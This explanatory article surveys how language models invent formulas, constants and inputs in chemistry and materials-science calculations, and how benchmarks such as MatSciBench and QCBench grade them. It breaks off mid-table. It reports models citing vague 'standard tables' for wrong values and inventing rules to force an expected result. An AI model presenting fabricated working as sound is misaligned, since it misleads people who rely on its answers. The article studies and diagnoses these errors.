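# Invented formulas and constants in language-model solutions to chemistry and materials-science problems, and how they are detected

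## What an invented formula or constant is

Large language models can solve many of the numerical exercises in university chemistry and materials-science textbooks, and they write out their working. Sometimes the working contains an invented formula, which is an equation that nobody has derived from theory or fitted to data, or an invented constant, such as a density that no handbook lists. The model then uses it in the rest of the calculation. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, but that word also covers false biographies, imaginary court cases and much else. The narrower terms are more useful for quantitative problems because a reader can identify the line where the invention occurs.

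A problem is "quantitative" here only if it needs formulas and step-by-step computation and ends in a number, which is how *QCBench*, a set of chemistry calculations, defines the term (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Counting hydrogen atoms from a spectrum and balancing a reaction equation do not qualify. Those tasks have rules, but the solver has no physical law to choose and no constant to look up, and so has little room to invent a formula or constant.

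### How a solution is built

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a test drawn from textbooks, includes a problem that gives a modulus of resilience and asks for a yield strength. A metal's yield strength is the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. Its modulus of resilience is the energy that a unit volume absorbs up to that point. The answer is 926 MPa.

The solver first chooses a law. Below the yield point stress rises in proportion to strain, so the absorbed energy is the area of a triangle, $U_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_y\varepsilon_y$. The strain at yield equals $\sigma_y/E$, where $E$ is the stiffness of the metal (Young's modulus), and therefore

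$$U_r = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{2E}, \qquad \sigma_y = \sqrt{2U_rE}.$$

The solver next needs the constants, such as Young's modulus for steel, which is about 207 GPa in textbooks. It then substitutes the given resilience of 2.07 MPa and calculates $\sqrt{2 \times 2.07 \times 207{,}000} = 926$ MPa.

Suppose a solver cannot recall the law and writes $\sigma_y = (U_rE^2)^{1/3}$. The units are correct and the expression looks reasonable, but it has no derivation, and it gives about 4,460 MPa. This is an *invented formula*, a relation that neither the question nor accepted science supports. In chemistry, the relation is often a rate law, an equation for the speed of a reaction as a function of concentrations. Chemists find rate laws by experiment or derive them from a mechanism. Rate laws are easy to make up because almost any product of concentrations with small exponents looks plausible.

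An *invented constant* is a number that a solution presents as a known property or physical constant, although it comes from neither the question nor measured data. If the solver makes up a Young's modulus of 150 GPa for the steel, the answer drops to 788 MPa. The definition depends on where the number came from, so an invented constant can be close to the true value. A solver who guesses 190 GPa gets 887 MPa, which is about 4 per cent low.

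The third kind, an *invented input*, is a value, condition or process that the solver puts into a formula but the question does not give. For example, the solver might correctly start from the triangle but take the strain at yield to be 0.2 per cent. This figure is familiar because engineers use a 0.2 per cent offset to locate the yield point on a measured curve. The strain of this steel at yield is nearer 0.45 per cent, and the false input leads to an answer of 2,070 MPa.

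A solver can use a value from outside the question without inventing it. In another problem, the solver must work out how much copper to add to platinum to get a crystal with a unit-cell edge of 0.390 nm. The question gives the atomic weights but no densities. Its reference solution (the worked solution that comes with a test question and that graders treat as correct) uses densities of 8.94 and 21.45 g/cm³. A grader who flagged every number absent from the question would therefore flag the reference solution too. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead used atomic radii of 0.128 and 0.139 nm. All four numbers are real measured values. DeepSeek-V3 calculated 3.49 per cent copper by weight, against the reference's 2.83. Zhang and colleagues criticize its strategy, saying it should have worked through the density instead of averaging radii.

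### Errors that are not inventions

A *misapplied formula* is a real relation used where its conditions do not hold. The resilience formula assumes that the stress-strain curve is a straight line from zero stress to the yield point, so a solver who uses it on rubber, whose curve bends, misapplies it.

Misreading a question is different from inventing a formula or constant, and sometimes the question is partly at fault. One question in the set concerns a reaction that follows the Avrami equation, $y = 1 - \exp(-kt^n)$, which describes how the transformed fraction $y$ of a material grows with time. In the reference solution, "the rate" means one divided by the time to half-completion, which gives 0.0269 per second. DeepSeek-V3 differentiated the equation correctly, without inventing anything, and left the result as an expression in $t$. Zhang and colleagues class this as a failure to understand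 the question, but the question does not specify which rate to calculate.

An arithmetic slip is a calculation error made with the correct formula and values. For example, DeepSeek-V3 used the correct expression and values for the energy around a screw dislocation (a line defect in a crystal), but lost a power of ten when dividing $77 \times 10^9$ by $8.44 \times 10^{10}$ and got 0.48 instead of the reference value of 0.15.

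### Two sets of labels

Published counts of hallucination depend on which of these errors researchers include. For MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues defined error categories and had a second language model assign one to each wrong solution. "Hallucinated content" covers made-up inputs, processes or physical relations that are neither stated in the question nor scientifically accepted. Laws and formulas that the solver recalls or applies wrongly count as errors of domain knowledge, as do misused unit definitions and physical constants. Problem comprehension covers misread questions, dropped facts, confused symbols and unsupported assumptions. The remaining categories cover plans that cannot reach the goal, faulty calculation, faulty code, and other cases, including solutions marked wrong that turn out to be correct.

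Two of these boundaries are unclear. An unsupported assumption is nearly the same as an invented input, and the 0.2 per cent yield strain above could be described as either. A made-up Young's modulus could fall under hallucinated content or domain knowledge, because the definition of hallucinated content lists inputs, processes and relations but not constants, while the definition of domain knowledge mentions constants. The "hallucinated content" figure for MatSciBench therefore probably leaves out a fair number of invented constants and inputs.

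*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) classifies hallucinations differently, sorting them into six types to train a program that grades each step of a solution in school and competition mathematics. Three types are conflicts with the information the user gave, with the user's instructions, or with earlier steps of the same solution. The other three are calculation error, factual inconsistency and fabrication, which take outside knowledge or a tool to detect.

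The distinction between factual inconsistency and fabrication applies well to chemistry. A factual inconsistency is a false claim that can be checked against the world, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A fabrication has nothing to be checked against, such as a figure of 1.2 million for the population of Atlantis. Giving ordinary steel a Young's modulus of 150 GPa is a factual inconsistency, because any handbook lists the correct value. Giving it a "resilience exponent" of 0.33 is a fabrication, because no engineer has defined such a quantity. Someone who looks up the exponent will find nothing, which is weaker evidence of an error than a contradicting handbook value, because a genuine constant can also be obscure.

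The table sets the terms against both schemes. The right-hand column is an extension, since Li and colleagues wrote their definitions for mathematics.

| Error | Category under Zhang and colleagues | Type under Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented formula | Hallucinated content | Fabrication, or factual inconsistency where an accepted law contradicts it |
| Invented constant | Hallucinated content or domain knowledge | Factual inconsistency where a measured value exists, otherwise fabrication |
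| Invented input | Hallucinated content or problem comprehension | Fabrication, or context inconsistency where it contradicts the question |
| Misapplied formula | Domain knowledge | Factual inconsistency |
| Misreading | Problem comprehension | Context or instruction inconsistency |
| Arithmetic slip | Calculation | Calculation error |

Everything in the right-hand column is a hallucination by definition, even a perimeter of 16 for a rectangle of 4 by 3. In the middle column, only the first three rows can be hallucinations. Two studies of the same solutions can therefore report very different hallucination rates, meaning the share of solutions counted as containing invented content.

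### A borderline case

Even fixed definitions leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them, as a worked example in *MatSciBench* shows. The question gives the atomic radius of silicon, $r = 0.117$ nm, and asks for the number of atoms per nanometre along the [111] direction, which is the body diagonal of the cubic unit cell. Neighbouring silicon atoms touch along this diagonal, so their centres are $2r$ apart. This distance is a quarter of the diagonal, which is therefore $8r$, or 0.936 nm. The diagonal holds two atoms, so the correct answer is 2.14 per nanometre, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 8.55.

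The model related the cell edge $a$ to the radius $r$ by $a = 4r/\sqrt{3}$, where silicon requires $a = 8r/\sqrt{3}$. Zhang and colleagues label this a domain-knowledge error and call the relation a misremembered fact about how silicon atoms touch, though their own explanation wrongly places the contact along ⟨110⟩ directions. The formula is correct for body-centred cubic metals such as iron, so a grader who recognises it will call it misapplied. Otherwise, the grader will see a physical relation that the question never states and that is false for silicon, which roughly matches the wording of "hallucinated content".

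A later error in the solution is harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3 also spaces atoms evenly along the whole diagonal at intervals of $\sqrt{3}a/4$, so even with the correct cell edge, the rest of its method gives 4.27 atoms per nanometre, still twice the reference. That interval is the right distance between neighbours in silicon, but half of the positions it implies are empty. The error could be called either a real fact applied too broadly or an invented arrangement of atoms, and a scheme with one label per solution doesn't require a choice between them.

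A workable way to tell an invented relation from a misapplied one is to look for a system in which it holds. If there is one, the solver has misapplied the relation; if a competent search finds none, "invented" is the better word. Zhang and colleagues' example of hallucinated content is clearly invented by this test. DeepSeek-V3 made the growth constant of nickel oxide depend on the cube of the lattice parameter and the inverse square root of the oxygen pressure, and Wagner's accepted theory of oxide growth contains no such expression. The test still depends on how much the grader knows, and even specialists with written definitions disagree somewhat. When five language-technology researchers labelled mathematics solutions by the six types of Li and colleagues, their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79.

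### Three tests

MatSciBench (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) contains 1,340 questions from ten university textbooks, three of which supply more than three-quarters of the total. About 92 per cent of the questions have numerical answers and the rest have formulas as answers; 315 come with an image and 944 with a worked solution. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the reference, a margin called the tolerance. The main comparison covers six reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer (GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B), and five non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions without images, at 77 per cent. The non-reasoning models also attempted the questions with Python code and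 with self-correction, in which a model checks and revises its own answer without outside information. The error labelling covered only the non-reasoning models, so the MatSciBench figures on hallucinated content do not apply to reasoning models.

QCBench, from August 2025, is slightly older and much smaller. Xie and colleagues collected 350 chemistry calculations in seven subfields, 250 of them from existing tests and the rest from textbooks. Because more than half (187) are physical chemistry, they also report results on a balanced subset of 84. They tested 24 models, including o3, o4-mini, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On the full set, o3 had the highest average across the subfields, 46.8 per cent under the more lenient of two marking methods. Both methods use final-answer grading, which marks a solution only by whether its last number or expression matches the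 reference, so QCBench scores do not directly measure how often models invent formulas or constants.

*OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, May 2026) tests the newest models of the three. It has 3,171 questions, 1,910 of them calculations and 1,261 requiring a written answer. They cover 19 subfields of materials science, including some that were rare in earlier tests, such as welding and gemology. The 13 models include Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3 and Qwen3.6 Plus, and older ones such as o3 and GPT-4o. Each calculation has one or more answer slots with set units and precision, and a slot is marked correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 filled 30.1 per cent of the slots correctly and GPT-5.5 25.5 per cent. The human reference score was 26.9 per cent, which suggests that the strict marking accounts for part of the low scores. None of the three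 tests includes models released after May 2026.

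## The kinds of invention found in model solutions

### Invented relations

The fullest published example of an invented formula is DeepSeek-V3's answer to a nickel oxidation problem, which Zhang and colleagues print in an appendix to *MatSciBench*. Nickel heated in air grows an oxide layer, and the parabolic rate constant $K_x$ measures how fast the layer thickens. The question gives the diffusion coefficient of nickel in the oxide at 1000 °C ($D = 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ cm²/s), the oxide's free energy of formation (−126 kJ/mol), its lattice parameter ($a = 0.418$ nm) and a measured $K_x$ of $2.9 \times 10^{-13}$ cm²/s. The solver must calculate $K_x$ from theory, assuming that nickel diffusion limits the growth.

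The reference solution uses Wagner's theory of oxidation, which for this oxide reduces to

$$K_x = \frac{D}{2}\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{air}}}{P_{\text{int}}}.$$

The two pressures are those of oxygen in the air (0.21 atm) and at the boundary between metal and oxide ($4.56 \times 10^{-11}$ atm, calculated from the free energy). The logarithm is then 22.24 and $K_x$ is $3.1 \times 10^{-13}$ cm²/s, close to the measured value.

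DeepSeek-V3 began correctly and found almost the same boundary pressure. It then stated, without any derivation, that

$$K_x = D \cdot \frac{a^3}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{P_{\text{int}}^{1/2}}.$$

(Zhang and colleagues' commentary gives the middle factor as $a^{3/2}$, apparently a misprint.) DeepSeek-V3 seems to have assembled the formula from available quantities. $D$ and $a$ come from the question, and $1/P_{\text{int}}^{1/2}$ is an equilibrium constant that the model had calculated a few lines earlier. Wagner's formula doesn't use the lattice parameter, but it includes the oxygen pressure in the air. DeepSeek-V3 left that pressure out, so the invented formula gives the same oxide growth rate in a near-vacuum as in air. It also has the wrong units.

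An arithmetic error makes the formula look less wrong than it is. The formula gives $1.48 \times 10^{-31}$, but DeepSeek-V3 multiplied by the last factor twice and reported $2.15 \times 10^{-26}$, which is still 13 orders of magnitude too small.

The model then wrote that the result didn't fit the expected size and gave a "correct" formula that was identical to the first. It did this more than twenty times. Zhang and colleagues note that the repetition starts after the hallucinated content appears, but the invention may not be the cause. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word and loops are common. The question also included a measured value that exposed the mismatch. Most textbook questions don't, and the model would probably have used the invented formula in those without comment.

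The silicon solution discussed earlier reads just as confidently, though DeepSeek-V3 took the cell edge from a real formula for another structure ($a = 4r/\sqrt{3}$). The error shows in the next line of the working, where the spacing between neighbouring atoms comes out at 0.117 nm. That is only one atomic radius, so the atoms would overlap. DeepSeek-V3 then counted the atoms a second way and again got 8.55 per nanometre, but only because both counts use the same wrong cell edge.

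Rate laws are harder to judge by eye. Hydrogen and bromine react to form hydrogen bromide, H₂ + Br₂ → 2HBr. In a constructed example, a solver sees one molecule of each reactant in the equation and writes

$$\text{rate} = k[\text{H}_2][\text{Br}_2].$$

This looks like ordinary chemistry, but it is not how the reaction behaves. Max Bodenstein and Samuel Lind measured the reaction in the early 1900s and found

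$$\text{rate} = \frac{k[\text{H}_2][\text{Br}_2]^{1/2}}{1 + k'[\text{HBr}]/[\text{Br}_2]}.$$

At the start there is no hydrogen bromide, so the denominator in the measured law is 1 and the rate is proportional to the square root of the bromine concentration. Doubling the bromine therefore multiplies the initial rate by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, rather than by 2 as the solver's law predicts.

The half power comes from the mechanism. Bromine molecules split into pairs of atoms, which also recombine, and at equilibrium the concentration of atoms is proportional to $[\text{Br}_2]^{1/2}$. A bromine atom then reacts with a hydrogen molecule, and this slow step sets the overall rate. The overall equation doesn't show these steps, so its coefficients reliably give the exponents only when a reaction happens in a single step.

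Detecting the error therefore means checking how the solver justifies the rate law. The justification should be a measurement or a mechanism, and "the coefficients are both one" is neither. The final number may not reveal the error. If the solver fits $k$ to a rate measured at one pair of concentrations, the wrong law gives exactly the right rate at that point, and the error shows only when the concentrations change.

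Whether this law counts as invented is debatable. The reaction of hydrogen with iodine follows $k[\text{H}_2][\text{I}_2]$, so a grader could say that the solver applied a real law to the wrong halogen. "Invented" fits better if the solver says the exponents come from the chemical equation, and "misapplied" fits better if the solver cites the iodine reaction. If the solver gives no justification, the grader has to guess where the law came from.

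A model can also use a real formula that applies to a different kind of object. *Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote down the formulas it needed before reasoning, describes a problem that requires the de Broglie formula, $\lambda = h/mv$. The model instead collects a "wavelength formula". Suppose this is the formula for light, $\lambda = hc/E$. For an electron moving at 1,000 km/s, the de Broglie formula gives 0.73 nm, while the formula for light gives 436 nm if $E$ is the electron's kinetic energy.

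An unfamiliar term in a formula doesn't prove that anything is wrong, however. Liu and colleagues print a 2026 solution by GPT-5.5 that they label a formula error. The question asks for the density of a foam that is 4 per cent polyurethane and 96 per cent pores. GPT-5.5 included the weight of the air in the pores and got 0.037 g/cm³, where the reference has 0.036. The question came with a table that gave the density of air, and adding the two contributions is physically valid. The same solution gives the weight of a sheet of foam as 14.899, where the reference has 0.032. This difference is mostly one of units, since 14.4 grams is 0.032 pounds and the question doesn't name a unit.

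### Invented constants

Invented constants tend to come with a vague reference to authority. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 57 physics problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research, includes an example from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. In an undergraduate quantum mechanics problem, QwQ presented Clebsch-Gordan coefficients, which describe how two angular momenta combine, as coming "from standard tables or textbooks". For one combination of two spin-1 particles, it gave $\sqrt{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{1/3}$. The correct values are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$.

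The squares of QwQ's numbers add up to one, as they must for such coefficients, so a quick check would not catch the error. Both numbers appear in standard tables, in the entry for spin 1 combined with spin ½. QwQ may have recalled a neighbouring entry, much as DeepSeek-V3 recalled the geometry of iron for silicon. The solution cites only "standard tables", without identifying one, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

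Another sign is a value that is too neat. In one example from Chung and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes asserted that an integral equals $\pi/2$ but could not give a coherent proof despite repeated requests. Neither Mathematica nor Maple can evaluate the integral exactly, but its numerical value is 1.652, so $\pi/2$ is about 5 per cent too low. The experts' own solution, a legitimate polynomial approximation, gives 1.546, which is even less accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have shown that the model's answer was unfounded.

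Newer models pose a different difficulty, because their solutions may not show the constants they used. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 how many load cycles an aluminium aircraft part with a small crack could survive. According to the visible working, the model integrated the fatigue crack-growth law and got about 12,000 cycles, while the reference answer is 4,240. The law contains constants that depend on the alloy, but the working shows none of them. Liu and colleagues label the case a calculation error, which may be right, but the working would look the same if the model had invented a constant.

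They also asked for the heat of the reaction between acetic acid and ethanol, which produces ethyl acetate and water. The standard method is to add the heats of combustion of the reactants and subtract that of the ester. GPT-5.5 described this method correctly, said that the "tabulated values" give −3.9 kJ/mol, and rounded to −4. It didn't write the values down. The reference answer is 12, and Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 combined signs or table values incorrectly. But the reference's own sum is

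$$(-875 - 1368) - (-2231) = -12,$$

so the answer key has lost a minus sign. Common handbook values give about −3. GPT-5.5 was probably nearer the truth than the key, and nobody can confirm it from the working.

Models can also leave out a necessary constant. Miret and Krishnan (2024), in *Are LLMs Ready for Real-World Materials Discovery?*, examined GPT-4's mistakes on 650 materials-science questions, where it scored 62 per cent overall but only 39 per cent on the numerical ones. They found wrong substitutions, wrong unit conversions, and conversions that omitted constants such as the speed of light or Avogadro's number. An omission is easier to diagnose than an invention because the answer is wrong by a recognisable factor, such as $6.02 \times 10^{23}$, whereas an invented constant can be wrong by any amount.

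### Invented inputs and processes

An invented input is easy to overlook because it appears in a correct formula. Suppose a question asks for the work done when one mole of an ideal gas at 300 K expands from 10 to 20 litres against a constant outside pressure of 1 atm. The work is the outside pressure times the change in volume, or 1,013 joules. A solver who begins "for this reversible expansion" will instead use $RT\ln(V_2/V_1)$ and get 1,729 joules. The formula is real and every number in it is correct, but the solver invented the word "reversible", which means that the outside pressure falls in step with the pressure of the gas. If the solver had used the same formula without that word, a grader would more likely call the formula misapplied.

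To find such inventions, a reader has to match every value and condition in the solution to a phrase in the question. Some solvers make this easy by writing "assume a temperature of 298 K". The assumption is more dangerous when they list the temperature under "given", as if the question had supplied it.

Sometimes a model replaces an input given in the question with a more common one. One TPBench problem asks for a correction to a particle's magnetic moment and defines the strength of an interaction with an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$. According to Chung and colleagues, the model recalled a solution from the literature and didn't account for the factor. The interaction's contribution is proportional to the square of its strength, so it comes out twice as large as it should.

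A value can follow from the question without being stated there, so matching inputs to the question requires some care. In another of Liu and colleagues' problems, a laboratory quenches a sample of aluminium, holds it at 0 °C for 95 minutes, and then warms it to 22 °C, while a graph shows its electrical resistance. The task is to find the energy that a vacancy (an empty site in the crystal) needs to move. GPT-5.5 used 5 minutes for the warmer stage, while the reference uses 100 minutes. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a misreading of the graph.

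If the sample spent its first 95 minutes at 0 °C, a measurement at 100 minutes comes after only 5 minutes at 22 °C, though a strict grader might still call the 5 minutes an invented input. GPT-5.5 got 80.9 kJ/mol. The reference calculation gives 15.7 kJ/mol, and the answer key has 1.569, apparently because of a power-of-ten error. Measured values for aluminium are around 60 kJ/mol, so GPT-5.5's interpretation seems better.

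### Invented rules that force a result

A solver who has made a mistake but knows roughly what the answer should look like can invent a step to reach that answer. Chung and colleagues report two cases, both from physics.

GPT-4o was working out how an electromagnetic wave behaves in a conducting material. The wave number $k$ has to be complex, because its imaginary part describes how the wave dies away. GPT-4o wrote

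$$k = \sqrt{\omega\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\omega\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{i}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency and $\sigma$ the conductivity. The left side is an ordinary positive number and the right side is complex. With $\omega\sigma = 4$, the line states that 2 is approximately $1.41 + 1.41i$.

The right side is the standard result for a good conductor, where $k^2 = i\omega\sigma$ and the square root of $i$ gives the bracket. GPT-4o probably lost the $i$ at an earlier step and then restored its effect without justification. Chung and colleagues record GPT-4o dropping a factor of $i$ from a very similar expression. A reader who looked only at the end of the solution would see nothing wrong.

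OpenAI's o1 produced the second case in a particle physics calculation. Its expression contained the product $(1 + \gamma_5)(1 - \gamma_5)$, where $\gamma_5$ is a matrix whose square is 1. The product is therefore zero, as o1 noted, and the whole expression vanishes. It then wrote that "to avoid vanishing of the trace" the two factors had to be expanded without combining them. No such rule exists, and multiplying out in any order gives $1 - \gamma_5 + \gamma_5 - 1 = 0$. The expression was wrong to begin with, but o1 still reached the correct final result in one of several attempts. Chung and colleagues think it guessed or remembered the answer.

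The wording is the best clue here. A normal step follows from something earlier in the solution, but o1 justified its step by the result it would produce. Phrases such as "to obtain a positive value" or "to match the expected result" are suspect for the same reason.

The same thing could easily happen in chemistry. In a constructed example, a solver wants the voltage of a cell made from zinc and copper, whose standard potentials are −0.76 and +0.34 volts. Subtracting zinc's potential from copper's gives the correct voltage, 1.10 volts. The solver adds them by mistake, gets −0.42, and writes that "since a working cell has a positive voltage, we add the magnitudes", which also gives 1.10. One way to test such a rule is to try it on another cell. For copper and silver, with potentials of +0.34 and +0.80 volts, the rule gives 1.14 volts, but the correct voltage is 0.46.

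DeepSeek-V3 did not do this in the nickel oxide problem, even though it had the measured value. It kept its invented formula and missed the target, which makes the error easier for a grader to catch.

### What the error analyses count

Several groups have sorted the mistakes models make on chemistry and materials problems, but their categories rarely isolate inventions. *MaScQA*, by Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 650 questions that Miret and Krishnan discuss, and classes about 72 per cent of errors as conceptual. A conceptual error could be an invented formula, a real formula used in the wrong place, or a principle that the model never applied.

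*Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models* comes closest to separating invented formulas from other errors. Its annotators examined all 113 problems that GPT-4 got wrong with the paper's prompting method. On average across four sets of chemistry problems, 13.7 per cent of the errors came from incorrect formulas, 25.9 per cent from formulas irrelevant to the problem, and about 35 per cent from faulty reasoning. The incorrect formulas include both invented ones and real ones that GPT-4 remembered slightly wrong, so invented formulas probably caused fewer than one error in seven, although some could have been counted as reasoning errors. Still, GPT-4 seems to have picked the wrong real formula about twice as often as it wrote down a false one.

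That count was for GPT-4 in 2023, and there is no equivalent for the models of 2026. Liu and colleagues sort errors into calculation, formula, concept, unit conversion, rounding, image reading and format, with no category for hallucination. Their formula category can include valid relations, as the foam problem shows.

*MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination among the main failures on its 1,757 graduate-level materials questions, but the questions require explanations or yes-or-no answers, not calculations. Its example of hallucination is an answer about how a polymer coating repels proteins. The answer makes false statements about which versions of the coating attract more protein, but it contains no formula or constant. *SciBench*, an older set of university science problems, is sometimes cited on this subject too. Zhang and colleagues summarise its finding as a flawed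 understanding of formulas and principles, which also covers much more than invention.

### Why models invent

The simplest explanation for an invented formula is that the model cannot recall the one it needs and produces something that resembles a formula. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) examined GPT-4's work on 100 problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination and found 80 errors. In 34 of them GPT-4 failed to retrieve a concept or fact that the problem required, in 30 it made a mistake in computation, and in 15 it had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation. These counts are consistent with the explanation because recall failed often, but they don't show whether GPT-4 then invented a formula, used a different real one or gave up.

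An experiment by Liu and colleagues is further evidence against the idea that missing formulas cause most of the errors. When the prompt contained the correct formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a sample of 458 questions rose from 25.5 to 35.6 per cent, and GPT-5.5's rose from 23.4 to 28.0 per cent. Recall matters, but most of the errors have other sources, including the strict marking. The experiment measured accuracy, not invention, so the models may have stopped inventing formulas but made other mistakes.

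A second explanation is that models fall back on familiar templates. Chung and colleagues noticed that when the intermediate steps became too complicated, reasoning models such as o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 often stopped calculating and presented a result from the literature, with a phrase such as "a short calculation shows". One problem used an unusual sign convention, and every advanced model they tested left out the resulting minus sign. o3-mini's solution described its version as the "well-known and consistent choice". GPT-4o made a similar error with a particle trapped between two walls. The problem placed the walls at $-L/2$ and $L/2$, but part of GPT-4o's answer was the textbook solution for walls at 0 and $L$.

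These cases are persuasive but only observational. OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of its models, so Chung and colleagues could not rule out that o3-mini did the calculation in hidden reasoning, although they saw no evidence of it. A proper test would give a model the same problem in a familiar and an unfamiliar convention and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues came closest in another part of their experiment, where they mixed the correct formulas with those for similar problems. All four models scored about two percentage points lower than with the correct formulas alone. Plausible alternatives therefore mislead models a little, at least when they are in the prompt. It is still unknown whether templates from training have a larger effect.

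Templates also explain misapplied formulas better than invented ones. One would expect the silicon error from a model that defaults to a familiar relation. The nickel oxide formula isn't a familiar one, so a gap in recall seems the more natural explanation for it.

The third possible explanation is pressure to answer. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to replace each empty answer slot with a final number, formula or expression, and gave it no option to answer "I don't know". Scoring also usually rewards a guess over a blank. A model that lacks a constant then has little alternative to making one up. Cheung and colleagues, whose questions call for free explanation, found that responses sometimes did include an admission of ignorance. One response to a question about a protein involved in photosynthesis stated that the model was not aware of any information on the point, then described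 the background in general terms. This suggests that the format of the question matters, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. None of these groups ran the direct test, which would be to give models the same calculations with and without permission to leave an answer blank.

Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem, since each extra step can introduce a false claim. Cheung and colleagues tested models on their yes-or-no questions with and without it. All of the open-weight models did worse with it, which the researchers attribute to incorrect facts in the intermediate steps. The larger commercial models mostly did not. Grok-3 improved from 65 to 71 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69 to 70, while Gemini 2.0 Flash slipped from 73 to 72. If the explanation is right, it applies mainly to models that lack the facts to fill in the steps correctly.

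## Grading the final answer

Most published scores on quantitative questions come from final-answer grading, which ignores the working. The method is practical for thousands of solutions. It catches an invented constant only if the constant moves the answer by more than the grader's tolerance.

The grading program first has to find the answer, so test designers tell the model where to put it. Zhang and colleagues ask for the answer in a box, without its unit. Xie and colleagues ask for the number in a box, with the unit just after it. In *ChemPro*, a set of 4,100 school-level chemistry questions, Baranwal and Vyas (2026) have the model write its answer under the heading "FINAL ANSWER", and a text-matching program extracts the number.

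The program then converts both answers to a common form, so that 1/4, 0.25 and $2.5 \times 10^{-1}$ count as the same number. Units cause more trouble, because a grader that compares only the numbers will reject 370,000 MPa when the reference answer is 370 GPa, even though the two are equal.

One ChemPro question asks for the moles of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions, and the reference answer is 2.0. A model answered $1.2044 \times 10^{24}$, which is 2 moles expressed as a number of particles. Baranwal and Vyas say that the model fell for a trick question. But the reference answer makes sense only if the question means the one extra electron on each ion. A fluoride ion has ten electrons in total, so the literal answer is 20 moles, which would also have been marked wrong.

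Finally, the program compares the two numbers. This doesn't work for formulas, because the same formula can be written in many ways. MatSciBench therefore uses a model judge, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, to make the final decision on its formula questions. The judge's instructions are to compare the two answers without solving the problem and to tolerate small numerical differences.

### Tolerances and exact matches

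The tests differ widely in what they accept as a match.

| Test | Rule | Accepted when the reference is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MatSciBench | Within 5 per cent of the reference | 95 to 105 |
| ChemPro, tolerant | Difference of at most 10 per cent of the average of the two answers | 90.5 to 110.5 |
| ChemPro, exact | Same number | 100 |
| QCBench, basic mode | Relative difference of at most one in a million | 99.9999 to 100.0001 |
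| QCBench, pro mode | Comparison adjusted to the number of decimal places | Depends on the decimal places given |
| QCBench, strict | A small language model called xVerify decides | Whatever xVerify considers equivalent |
| OmniMatBench | Same entry in the answer slot after normalisation | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues chose a 5 per cent tolerance to allow for approximations in calculation and for values that a model reads off an image. QCBench's basic mode is far too strict for such approximations. Using 8.314 instead of 8.314462618 J/(mol·K) for the gas constant changes an answer proportional to it by about 56 parts in a million, which is enough to fail, even though 8.314 is a rounded value and not an invented one. QCBench's main tolerant scores use pro mode, which is meant to allow this kind of rounding.

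The choice of tolerance can double a model's score. Xie and colleagues re-marked the raw numerical answers of all 24 models while gradually widening the accepted error. Grok-3 rose from about 38 to 68 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 33 to 66, and OpenAI's o3 from above 42 to above 80. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, so comparisons between models depend much less on the tolerance than absolute scores do. The additional answers accepted could contain rounding differences, slightly wrong constants or plain mistakes, and the scores don't distinguish between these.

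Baranwal and Vyas interpret the two ChemPro scores more confidently, taking the tolerant score as a measure of conceptual understanding and the exact score as a measure of computational precision. They tested mostly open-weight models with 7 to 78 billion parameters, plus OpenAI models up to o1 and o3-mini. The average tolerant score fell between the easiest section and the hardest, which comes from an Indian engineering entrance examination. It dropped from 100 to 60.0 per cent in biochemistry, 94.1 to 47.8 in inorganic chemistry, 87.0 to 45.5 in organic chemistry and 79.3 to 52.3 in physical chemistry.

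The exact scores for these models appear only in charts. For seven further models, the paper reports "numerical accuracy" in a table but doesn't specify the scoring rule, so Qwen3-14B's 14.2 per cent on the hardest section could be either kind of score. The interpretation is also too generous, because a model that invents a density 8 per cent above the true one can pass the tolerant rule and get credit for understanding.

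### Does QCBench measure self-correction?

Xie and colleagues marked the QCBench answers both in pro mode and with xVerify. Several leading models scored higher under the stricter method, contrary to what one would expect. The scores are averages over the seven subfields of the full set, in per cent.

| Model | Tolerant | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.8 | 45.7 | −1.1 |
| Grok-4 | 43.3 | 46.1 | +2.8 |
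| o4-mini | 41.1 | 40.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 40.1 | 41.9 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.4 | 42.7 | +4.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.2 | 18.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18.8 | 17.8 | −1.0 |

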